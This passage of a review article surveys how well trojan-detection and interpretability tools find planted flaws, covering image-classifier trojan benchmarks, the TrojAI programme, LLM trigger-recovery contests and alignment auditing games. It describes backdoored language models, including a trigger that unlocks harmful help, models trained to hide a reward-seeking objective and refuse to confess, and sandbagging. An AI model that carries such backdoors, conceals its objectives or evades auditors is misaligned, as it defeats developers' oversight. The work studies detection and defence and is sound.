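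The second challenge was to name the secret triggers of another four natural-feature trojans. Entrants knew the target classes and could use any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, with attack success rates between 18% and 40%. Five teams made 20 guesses in total and got 15 right, and two of the teams named all four triggers.

This result is better than the survey scores would suggest, and it shows that people can find some triggers without a list. But the entrants were specialists who could test the network directly, while survey participants had only the pictures. An entrant who suspected a carrot could paste carrots into photographs and check whether the network classified them as "drum". The two challenges measured different abilities, and the second is closer to what an auditor does.

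Some of the guesses that the organisers marked wrong may have reflected real associations in the network that nobody had planted. The team using SNAFUE guessed "boxing gloves" for the trojan that produces "punching bag" and "barrel" for the one that produces "drum". A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may well lean towards "punching bag" when shown boxing gloves.

Both teams with perfect scores compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Angus Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, ranks words by how sensitive a class's output is to the concept they name, then finds words whose concepts affect the trojaned network's output much more than an ordinary ImageNet classifier's. Yun and colleagues looked for classes that only the trojaned network confused. Both approaches resemble model diffing, which compares a model's internals with those of a related model, usually the one it was fine-tuned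 from. This makes sense when a developer has a trusted earlier version and suspects the latest round of training. It cannot reveal a flaw that both versions share, and the competition included no such flaws.

### Saliency maps that had the trigger in view

Attribution methods need an input, so Casper and colleagues gave them an easier task. They applied 16 methods to images that already contained a patch trigger and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each saliency map and the patch's true location. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using the network. Most methods struggled to beat this baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

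Researchers already had reason to compare saliency maps with edge detectors, since randomisation tests in 2018 had shown that some maps hardly change when a network's weights are scrambled. On their project page, Casper and colleagues describe their own result more mildly, saying that some methods beat the edge detector, though not by much, and that the rest are not necessarily useless. The task was still about as favourable to the maps as it could be, because the trigger was in the picture, and a map that cannot point it out there is unlikely to help anyone find a trigger that is absent from the picture.

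Tests of this kind on ImageNet classifiers predate the human surveys. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) trojaned 36 classifiers and scored seven saliency methods automatically. One score was the overlap between the highlighted region and the trigger, as a fraction of the total area they cover. For the other, they replaced the highlighted pixels with those of the original image and checked whether the network then classified the image correctly. They added the second score because a trojaned network may not rely on the whole trigger.

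The two scores sometimes gave opposite results. In a ResNet-50 with a small trigger in the corner, the Grad-CAM method had an overlap of only 0.16, but replacing the pixels it highlighted restored the right answer every time. The highlighted region covered the whole trigger but was much larger than it. No method was best on every network. Occlusion did well on triggers in a fixed corner and badly on triggers in random positions (overlaps of 0.54 and 0.10 for large triggers in one network). Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed steps in which its window moves.

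These results weaken the edge-detector comparison a little. The true location of a patch is where the researchers pasted it, but the network may use only some of those pixels. A map that marked only the pixels the network relied on would be a more accurate explanation but would correlate less well with the full patch.

### Flaws other than trojans

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, asked whether visualisations look different at all when something is wrong with a model. They compared 24 abnormal ResNet-50s with 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in their random starting point. Some of the abnormal models had backdoors. Others relied on a class number printed in the corner of the image, or had trained on data with one class missing or with blurred faces. Another group had flaws that usually also lowered ordinary test accuracy, such as training on very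 noisy images.

For each visualisation method and input image they computed an anomaly score,

A = (average distance from the suspect model's visualisation to the 12 normal ones) / (average distance among the normal ones),

where distance is a measure of how different two images look to people. A method detected a model if its average score over 50 images was higher than that of every normal model.

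All five methods detected nearly all the models in the last group, where a test set would usually have been enough. None detected any of the three models with a missing class or the one trained on blurred faces. For the other models, the ranking of methods depended on the flaw. A method called Caricatures detected all six backdoored models but only one of the four that relied on printed numbers. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, detected all four of those but only one of the backdoored models. A benchmark with only one of these two flaws would have shown a large gap between the methods, and which method came out ahead would have depended on the flaw.

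A second test used ROC-AUC to measure whether the anomaly score was higher on the inputs where a model misbehaves. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. The four attribution methods scored at least 0.94 on every backdoor. For the missing classes, only 2 of the 33 results exceeded 0.7. Trojans were among the easiest flaws to localise, which suggests that success on trojans may not carry over to other flaws.

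In their hospital-tag experiments from the same period, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The simplest gradient map scored 0.71 for dog-breed classifiers that relied on a tag and 0.76 for classifiers that ignored it. Someone who tested only the flawed classifiers would have wrongly credited the method with finding the flaw.

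The results of their study of 200 people favor the methods slightly more than its headline suggests. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment. Those who had no warning about misleading signals gave the flawed model a median of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds. So the explanations made people more doubtful, though not enough to reject the model, and one of the three also lowered ratings of the sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a measure for comparing all types of explanation, and its subtitle is a direct response to Adebayo and colleagues, claiming that some "may be effective" for unknown signals.

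### Whether trojans are too easy

If trojans are stronger associations than real flaws, as Casper and colleagues warn, a high score is weak evidence that a tool will find real flaws. A low score should be more informative, since a tool that misses the easy cases is unlikely to find the hard ones. Denain and Steinhardt make this argument about their own tests, which they designed to be easy. Casper and colleagues, however, say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool.

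The disagreement is about whether planted flaws are easier to find than real ones or merely different. Suppose an easy test is passed by 95% of the tools that work on real bugs and 60% of those that don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that a tool works by about 1.6, while a failure divides them by 8. But if the planted flaws differ from the ones some good tools are made for, so that only 70% of working tools pass and the 60% is unchanged, a failure lowers the odds by only a quarter. Style trojans may be an example, because a tool could capture a texture perfectly and still leave survey participants unable to name it.

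In the benchmark's results, stronger trojans were not easier to identify. The style trojans had attack success rates of 82% to 100%, and people almost never identified them. The natural-feature trojans had the lowest rates, and people identified them most often. In the competition, four of five teams found the chair, which had the lowest rate. Two entrants, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, found that the usual way of synthesising an image for a class tended to hide the trojan behind stronger features that the network had learned from ordinary training. Attack success rate is a rough measure of an association's strength, but these results suggest that the kind of trigger affected identification more than strength did.

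Casper and colleagues also tried SNAFUE on flaws that nobody had planted, in a smaller classifier. Earlier researchers had found nine cases in which pasting one natural image into another causes a particular mistake. SNAFUE found working images for all nine, with average success rates from 24% to 93%. These flaws are not obviously weaker than planted trojans, but they are probably among the more conspicuous natural flaws, since people had already found them. They then looked for images that would make a classifier mistake clothing for traffic objects, an error that matters for cars that must recognise pedestrians. Only 1 of 1,000 candidates worked at least half the time, and it is unclear whether the method failed or there was little to find. SNAFUE's 39% on the trojan survey did not predict either result.

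A high score on this benchmark is therefore best read as evidence that a tool can reveal a localised, nameable trigger when the user knows the target class. A low score counts against a tool only if the tool was meant to reveal such triggers and people could have recognised the answer. Neither score can be used to estimate how many real bugs the tool would miss.

Few researchers now use image classifiers to decide which interpretability tools to trust. The competition's organisers named language models as a next step, and the field has since moved to them through detection contests and audits. In detection contests such as the US government's TrojAI programme, entrants must decide whether a model contains a trojan, so the tests include the clean models that the surveys lacked. In audits, people or investigator agents examine a language model with a hidden behaviour and describe that behaviour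 in their own words. Their answers are no longer limited to the eight options, but someone must then judge whether a free-form answer is close enough to the truth.

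## Competitions to tell trojaned models from clean ones

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, tested detectors on mixed collections of clean and trojaned models from 2020 to 2024. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models, roughly half of them trojaned.

In the programme's scenario, a buyer gets a finished model from a vendor or a public website and cannot inspect the training data. A detector takes the model and returns a probability that it contains a trojan. The detector does not have to identify the trigger, so the task is in one respect easier than Casper and colleagues' task. But it is given no information about whether there is a trojan or what output the trojan would produce, which is closer to a real inspection.

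### How TrojAI built its tests

The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task and models. The first rounds used traffic-sign classifiers with 5 to 25 classes. Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2020), in *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks*, complained that nobody could yet describe how difficult such a challenge was. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, malware analysis, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

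In most rounds, the US standards institute NIST divided the models into three sets. In the image round of February 2021, it released 1,007 models as a public training set, with labels showing which were trojaned, and sequestered another 288 as a test set. Teams uploaded their detectors, and NIST ran them on the test models on machines cut off from the internet and returned the scores. This prevented teams from examining the test models by hand. But a team could submit about twice a day and adjust its detector after each score, gradually fitting it to the test models. NIST therefore kept a holdout set of another 288 models. If a detector did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, its developers had probably overfitted it to the test models.

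Good clean models were hard to make because a badly trained classifier also makes strange mistakes, and a detector might flag it for that reason alone. Ordinary networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to cause an error and can look much like triggers. The evaluation team therefore trained its models to be accurate and more resistant to adversarial examples, and left out those that were not accurate enough. This made the comparison fairer, but it also excluded some of the less accurate or less resistant models that a buyer might encounter. Even with these precautions, Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout the programme.

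Over time the team also released fewer training models, to encourage detectors that did not need hundreds of labelled examples. In the language-model round of October 2024, competitors had 11 training models, and NIST tested their detectors on 136 models.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis is a way to search for statistical traces of a trojan without running the model. A team computes statistics such as averages or eigenvalues from each layer's weights, then trains an ordinary classifier on them to separate trojaned models from clean ones. This is fast, and it worked best on small models when many labelled examples were available. In large models, the traces became too faint to detect.

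Trigger inversion uses feature synthesis to work backwards from an output to a possible trigger. For an image classifier, the detector synthesises a small patch for every class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a trojan. A program makes this judgement, whereas people made it in Casper and colleagues' surveys. Trigger inversion needs far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

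How the evaluators made the models affected which approach did better. Suppose they fine-tune a hundred models from one public model with weights w₀. Each new model has weights w₀ + δ, where δ is usually small. A detector with a copy of w₀ can subtract it and examine only δ, which must contain any trojan. If the evaluators instead train each model from a different random starting point, there is no shared w₀ to subtract. The models' weights then differ greatly even if the models behave almost identically, and most of those differences have nothing to do with trojans.

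The programme trained models from scratch when it could, to make the problem harder. It found that weight analysis suited fine-tuned models and that trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. A ranking of the two approaches on one kind of model may therefore not hold for the other. Fine-tuned test models are realistic if the worry is that someone downloads a popular model, plants a trojan and uploads the result under a similar name. They are less realistic for a developer checking a model it trained itself, because there may be no trusted earlier version.

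### Cross-entropy, ROC-AUC and fidelity

Early rounds ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and the detector gives a probability p, the loss on that model is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

A lower loss is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.69, and the programme set the target for early rounds at half that, 0.345.

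This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.999 probability of being trojaned, the loss is 6.9. If it gives 0.9, the loss is 2.3, although the buyer would reject the model in both cases. A detector that always answers 0.999 or 0.001 and is right about 95 of 100 models has an average loss of 0.346, which narrowly misses the target. If it answered 0.95 or 0.05 instead, its loss would fall to 0.199 and it would comfortably beat the target, even though its verdict on every model would be the same.

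Teams soon discovered this and began clipping their probabilities, which means moving extreme values away from 0 and 1. In the September 2022 image round, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In another round, cross-entropy and ROC-AUC ranked two detectors from the same team in opposite orders. The first output only two values, 0 and 0.92, and had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. The second, submitted later, had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244 but the best ROC-AUC of the round, 0.992.

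The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Halving every score keeps the ranking and therefore the ROC-AUC the same, so a team gains nothing by clipping.

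The change made sense for comparing detectors, but calibration matters to users. A buyer with a single model has no others to rank it against, so they need a trustworthy probability or a sensible threshold. ROC-AUC tests for neither, so a detector that gave every clean model a trojan probability of 0.97 and every trojaned model 0.98 would score a perfect 1.

Later rounds also tested mitigation, in which a team tries to remove the trojan and keep the model useful. The main score, called fidelity, is

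(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before,

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts attack success from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.60 to 0.54, it has removed 80% of the attack and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Combining accuracy and attack success into a single number hides the trade-off between them. A repair that kept accuracy unchanged but left attack success at 0.27 would also score 0.72, and a user worried about sabotage would probably prefer the repair that left attack success at 0.19. For language models, the programme measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. A repair that eliminates the trojan but drops accuracy from 60% to 25% has ruined the model, yet its fidelity is 0.42. Fidelity also covers only the planted trigger, so a repair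 could score well even if the model still responds to similar triggers.

### Why a good detector can be wrong about most of its alarms

In most TrojAI rounds, about half the models had trojans. The share is presumably much smaller among models that people download, so an alarm about one of those models is much more likely to be false.

If a detector flags 90% of trojaned models and 10% of clean ones, then out of 1,000 models, half of them trojaned, it flags 450 trojaned models and 50 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged models that are trojaned, is 90%. If a company instead scans 100,000 models and one in 1,000 is trojaned, the detector flags 90 of the 100 trojaned models and 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones. Precision falls to about 0.9%, so someone who investigated every flagged model would find a trojan about once in 112 attempts.

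The detector's sensitivity, false-alarm rate and ROC-AUC are the same in both cases. Calibration does not fix the problem, because a probability calibrated on an evenly divided test set is wrong for a population where trojans are rare. Evidence that justifies a probability of 90% when half the models are trojaned justifies only about 0.9% when one in 1,000 is.

For half the alarms to be correct at that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. The TrojAI rounds were too small to show that a detector is this good. The February 2021 test set had 144 clean models, and a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.09% would require testing roughly 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

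Such a detector can still be useful. A company could use it as a quick first check and follow up with slower ones, and a clean result would still lower the probability of a trojan about ninefold. But 90% sensitivity and 90% precision in a benchmark don't mean that nine in ten alarms will be right in practice.

### Testing the tests

TrojAI's evaluators used the accumulated submissions to test how far the scores could be trusted. They took detectors from three image rounds and ran each round's detectors on the other rounds' models. Many detectors did well on their own round and badly on the others, although the task was always to find trojans in image classifiers. One team's submissions generalized better with each round, and its February 2021 detectors also did well on models from August 2020, but the older training models were public by then. Generalizing to later models is harder, and none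 of the team's December 2020 detectors did well on the February 2021 models.

The evaluators then compared training, test and holdout scores for three teams in the February 2021 round. Detectors often did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones. One team made three submissions in a row that scored very well on the training set and poorly on the other two. Test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so repeated submissions had apparently not revealed much about the test set. This is good evidence that the withheld sets worked as intended, but the trojans in all three sets were made the same way, so the comparison doesn't show whether the detectors would work on trojans made another way.

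In another study, the evaluators examined which properties of a model made detectors fail. For each of the better detectors from each round, they fitted a decision tree that predicted from a model's settings whether the detector would classify it correctly. Changing the dataset or switching between familiar architectures often had no effect on the detectors, but their accuracy often varied with training details such as batch size, learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

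The kind of trigger could matter even more. In a text-summarisation round, the selected detectors had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88, but they recognised only 32% of the models that had one type of phrase trigger. In a round on recognising names in text, the selected detectors caught 47% of the models with one type of word trigger. A real attacker would presumably choose a trigger that detectors miss, so for security the score on the hardest kind of trigger may matter more than the average.

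Some findings reversed between rounds. In February 2021, trojaned image classifiers with lower accuracy were harder to detect, but in September 2022, detectors did worse on classifiers with higher accuracy. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors, the models or the balance of the dataset may explain the difference, but software incompatibilities prevented them from running the old detectors on the new models.

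They also warn that the tests covered only a tiny part of what was possible. For the February 2021 round, the settings they studied allowed about 900 million different models, and they analysed about 300. A random sample of 300 is enough to estimate an average success rate to within a few points, but too small to reliably find rare combinations of settings on which detectors fail. If one configuration in 500 defeats every detector, such a sample is more likely than not to miss it. A sample of any size would also leave out trojans that the programme's designers did not think of, because it draws only on their settings.

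More encouragingly, the TrojAI evaluators found that, in the two rounds they studied, a combination of detectors from several teams beat any combination from a single team. In Casper and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people who saw every method's output at once struggled to pick out the useful images. The TrojAI evaluators had hundreds of labelled models from which a program could learn which detectors to trust and when, but an auditor of a new kind of model would not have those labels.

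### Natural trojans

A clean model can have a weakness that behaves somewhat like a trojan. If nearly all the cows in a classifier's training photographs stand on grass, the classifier may learn to use grass as a sign of a cow. Someone could exploit this shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans" in their summary, although the evaluators who studied them preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because the word "trojan" implies intent.

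These flaws complicate scoring, because "clean" in TrojAI means only that the evaluators did not plant anything. If a detector flagged a dangerous natural flaw in a clean model, the result would count as a false alarm, even though the model's buyer might want to know about the flaw.

To look for such cases, the evaluators collected clean models that at least half the teams had misclassified. In most rounds these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. Their adversarial training (training on inputs optimised to fool the model) tended to be stronger, and in some rounds many shared a dataset. The evaluators did not establish whether these models had natural flaws or were just unusual in ways that confused the detectors.

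The round with the most candidates had 36 among its 252 clean models, but some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct. A separate chapter of the same report excludes that round from its analysis, partly because some of the supposedly clean models were poisoned. Planting flaws gives reliable ground truth only if the people planting them keep the poisoned and clean models separate.

A more direct experiment used the traffic-sign classifiers of September 2022. For each model, clean or trojaned, the evaluators optimised patches to cause a consistent mistake. Some of the patches for trojaned models recreated the planted trigger. Among small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a trojaned model and started from a class the trojan affected, 73% sent images to the same wrong class as the trojan did. Most of these patches also looked like the original trigger. In one case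 the planted trigger was a photo filter applied to the background, and an optimised patch placed on the sign itself had the same effect.

Once the evaluators set aside patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and trojaned models looked equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. The evaluators concluded that planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack and that natural vulnerabilities had probably not distorted the programme's scores. This is reassuring about the labels, at least for one kind of patch in one round, but it also supports Casper and colleagues' warning about the strength of planted triggers, which gives some reason to doubt TrojAI as a proxy for finding accidental flaws.

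Natural flaws can also look nothing like a patch. The evaluators trained a classifier on satellite images and found that its error rate for military facilities differed significantly in pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. They proposed using the largest such effect to measure a model's vulnerability, and left testing whether trojan detectors flag high-scoring models for future work.

Another gap is in testing trojans that work only occasionally. Most scores are for trojans with high attack success because the programme's designers wanted reliable triggers. Yet Reese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which backdoors with low success rates still made language models much easier to jailbreak, that is, to persuade to ignore their safety training. In one TrojAI round with game-playing agents, more reliable trojans appeared slightly harder to detect, but the round had only 48 test models and the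 margins of error overlapped.

### The verdict on language models

In the October 2024 language-model round, every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. If half the 136 test models were trojaned, random guessing would have an expected score of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.05, so even 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from luck. Cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than giving every model a 50% probability of being trojaned, because the detectors were often confident and wrong. The evaluators had made all the language models by fine-tuning, which had generally made trojans easier to find, so the results would probably have been no better on models trained from scratch.

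Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis. They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible text inputs and because newer triggers are subtler, and may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The results clearly show that the detectors failed. They are weaker evidence that detection is infeasible, because teams had only 11 labelled models to learn from and the programme held only one other round on detecting trojans in language models, with 12 test models. Probes for sleeper agents, discussed in a later section, have an easier task because they use a model's activations while it is responding to a particular input.

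The evaluators also tried to see what a trojan looks like inside a language model, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that gave harmful answers when a prompt ended with the word "CalatheaOrnata". When they asked it for help robbing a bank, it refused without the trigger but agreed enthusiastically when the trigger was added. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, and found that the harmful answer drew heavily on the trigger.

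One would expect this of a trojan, but the measurement exaggerates the effect. The model splits the trigger into seven pieces, and the researchers added up the attention to all seven. They acknowledge that this gives a split word a higher total than an unsplit one even if the model spreads its attention evenly. The study also covered only one prompt and a trigger the researchers already knew. The method helps describe a known trojan, but an auditor looking for an unknown one would not know which word to examine.

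### Eliciting the output without finding the trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic contest first held in 2022, moved to language models in 2023. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers planted 1,000 trojans in each of two open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each trojan linked a trigger phrase to a harmful target string, and each of the 100 target strings had ten triggers. Entrants knew the models were trojaned. They saw all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to guess the triggers for the other 80.

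The contest used two scores. Recall measured how closely the guesses resembled the planted triggers. For target i, with planted triggers Yᵢ and guesses Xᵢ, it is

Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ_{y∈Yᵢ} max_{x∈Xᵢ} BLEU(x, y),

where BLEU measures the overlap in words and short phrases between two texts, from 0 to 1. In other words, each planted trigger is matched with the guess most like it, and the score is the average resemblance. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate or REASR, ignored the planted triggers. It measured how closely the model's output matched the target when a guess was the prompt. The final ranking used the average of the two.

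The winning team had a REASR of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Its guesses made the model produce the harmful text almost every time but barely resembled the planted triggers. Most teams got a REASR close to 1, and even simple search methods that only observed the model's outputs could reach this. Sampling random sentences in the style of the known triggers gives a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best recall was 0.027 above the random baseline. That figure uses the bottom of the baseline's range, and the best recall was no higher than the top.

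Entrants elicited the target outputs with strings nobody had planted, which Maloyan and colleagues call unintended triggers. They also report that searches starting from a planted trigger often found a slightly different wording that forced the target more strongly. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase. This helped somewhat, but the planted triggers still did not consistently stand out.

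Part of the reason is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Training teaches the model to produce a given target in response to ten of them, but not to ignore all the rest. A search that rewards any string producing the target does not favor the ten planted strings over others that also produce it.

This makes exact recovery a poor measure of whether a method can expose dangerous behaviour. If an auditor finds any natural-looking prompt that makes a model write malicious code, the developer has a problem to fix, even if the attacker chose a different trigger. Exact recovery matters more when the developer wants to block the attacker's inputs or search the training data for the source of the poisoning. Both tasks require the real trigger, and an unrelated string that happens to work may not help.

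REASR has the opposite flaw of being too lenient. A strong enough search can often make an ordinary language model produce a chosen string, so success may show only that the search is powerful. The obvious control is to run the same search on Pythia before the trojans are planted. If the search forces the target strings just as easily there, a high REASR has nothing to do with trojans, but if it succeeds much sooner on the trojaned model, the difference is evidence that something was planted. One team in the contest proposed a related measure of how tightly a trojan is inserted, based on how often or how quickly a search succeeds from random starting points.

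Averaging recall and REASR made the ranking hard to interpret. The winner's average was 0.577, but an entrant with the same REASR who learned nothing about the triggers, and so had a chance-level recall of 0.14, would have averaged 0.564. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later contest on code-writing models that again scored both recall and REASR, with a limit of ten tokens per trigger. Reporting the two scores separately, each with its own baseline, would at least show which ability a method has.

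One team made its search for a target's trigger much faster by starting from a known trigger for another target, even when the two had nothing in common. This shortcut probably worked because the organizers had planted 1,000 trojans in one model with the same procedure. Someone inspecting a model with a single unknown trojan would have no known trigger to start from.

Maloyan and colleagues doubt that trigger recovery would be feasible against a competent attacker. A real defender might lack the list of harmful outputs, the example triggers and a copy of the original model, all of which helped in the contest. The list is probably the most important of these, because a defender without it must discover what the model has been trained to do before looking for the trigger. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test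 can find, although published work has demonstrated this only for toy models.

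## Audits of language models with planted hidden behaviours

Unlike entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, someone auditing a new language model usually doesn't know what they are looking for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a game closer to this situation. One group of researchers trained a hidden objective into a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four teams who knew nothing about the training tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

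### The auditing game

Developers commonly train chatbots to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on generated documents, including fake paper abstracts and company memos, that presented these errors as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five.

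The model exploited the five errors it had not been trained to exploit, as well as new errors that it first encountered in a prompt. A model that had only learned 47 habits would have had no reason to do this. The researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. These tests gave them better evidence for their ground truth than checking only the trained behaviours would have.

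The model sometimes admitted to this objective, so the researchers also trained the model to hide it. One of the 52 invented errors was that reward models punish any mention of flaws in a model's training. The training also included prompts designed to extract a confession.

Three teams could examine the model's internals and a representative sample of its training data, as a developer could. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. After an open-ended investigation, each team had to explain the cause of one of the model's odd behaviours and list other behaviours with the same cause. The first three teams all succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors.

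The auditors found the hidden behaviour in different ways. Some used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and having it continue from there. When the answer began with a supposed hidden scratchpad, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The fastest successful audit took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined which sparse autoencoder features became active. One feature responded most strongly to the documents about reward-model errors.

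Google DeepMind was concerned that some solutions to this exercise amounted to an elaborate text search. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, partly confirms this. When the researchers entered the same sentence into an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, it found the incriminating documents just as well.

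They also found a case where the search failed. Searching the training data with the model's chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors, and turning these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence that autoencoders can do more than search. However, the follow-up study was done by people who already knew the answer, and Adebayo and colleagues' experiments showed how much that can help.

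The losing team lacked both the training data and the model's internals, so its failure alone doesn't establish which mattered more. Anthropic emphasises the data, which is plausible given how the other teams won. But there were only four teams, which differed in size and experience, and the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from comparing them.

### Automated auditors

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) replaced the human teams with an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate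 to 42%.

If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time. So pooling many runs did about as well as making four independent attempts and always recognising a correct answer. Either the runs tended to miss the same things, or the agent combining them often failed to choose the right answer.

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and data search were key to winning the auditing game. They developed their auditing agent on the same game they used to test it, and they warn that this may have inflated its score despite their precautions. Unlike a person, the agent also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation. A tool that helps the agent may therefore not help a human auditor, and vice versa.

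### The 56 models of AuditBench

The game has a single target model, so a tool could do well on it by luck or because it suits that model. *AuditBench* (2026) has 56 targets, made by training each of 14 behaviours into a model in four ways. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as always flattering the user. Others appear only in narrow circumstances, such as inserting messages about AI welfare when the model's task appears to be generating training data. The main set uses Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

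The researchers trained half of the models on transcripts of another model that had been instructed to display the behaviour. They trained the other half on synthetic documents, 40,000 for each behaviour, that described PRISM-4 as a model that behaves this way. They then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour. For half of each group, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations from which they had removed any admissions. For the rest, they used KTO, a training method that also uses examples of confessions to avoid.

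Without KTO, models trained on transcripts confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51%. KTO reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. It can always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also has one additional tool. It keeps a log of its hypotheses and finishes with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judges whether any guess is correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, or 11,648 audits in all. (The runs are far from independent, since they cover only 14 behaviours.)

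### What the scoring rewards

The benchmark allows ten guesses per model and does not penalise nine wrong ones if the tenth is right, which rewards breadth. An agent could include in its guesses for every model that it flatters users, defers to them, promotes itself and encourages emotional attachment. Those four behaviours are on the benchmark's list, so a judge that accepted these guesses would credit the agent with 29% of the models without any audit. Someone who had read the published list could submit ten of the 14 behaviours every time and score 71%. A real auditor has no such list and would have to investigate every false accusation.

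The judge also has to decide how much of a behaviour a guess must capture. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reuses the AuditBench agent with a stricter rule that the final report must name the exact hidden preference, such as one for owls or Fanta. This rule is easy to apply when the answer is one word, but harder to apply to most AuditBench behaviours, which combine an action with a situation.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Under a looser scoring rule, their method succeeded in 58% of attempts, even though its descriptions never mentioned the cipher. A developer reading them would learn that the model had lost some of its safeguards, but not which messages bypass them.

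Averaging over 16 runs measures how often a tool succeeds on a single attempt. A tool that always works on half the models and never on the rest scores 50%, the same as a tool that works half the time on every model. The second tool is much better for a developer who can run it many times and check the findings, because it would almost certainly expose every behaviour at least once.

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the score does not measure false alarms. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), auditors examined two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and classified only one of the five correctly. Even if sandbagging is harder to detect than the behaviours in AuditBench, this result is a reason not to assume that an agent that succeeds on AuditBench would still succeed if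 some of the models had no planted behaviour.

An auditor can also correctly report a flaw that nobody planted. The AuditBench researchers scanned 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviour and found that the target had invented a reply from the user in 20% of them, nearly all from models trained with KTO. A bug in the training data had caused this, but an agent that reported the behaviour would have received no credit. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

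### Results by tool

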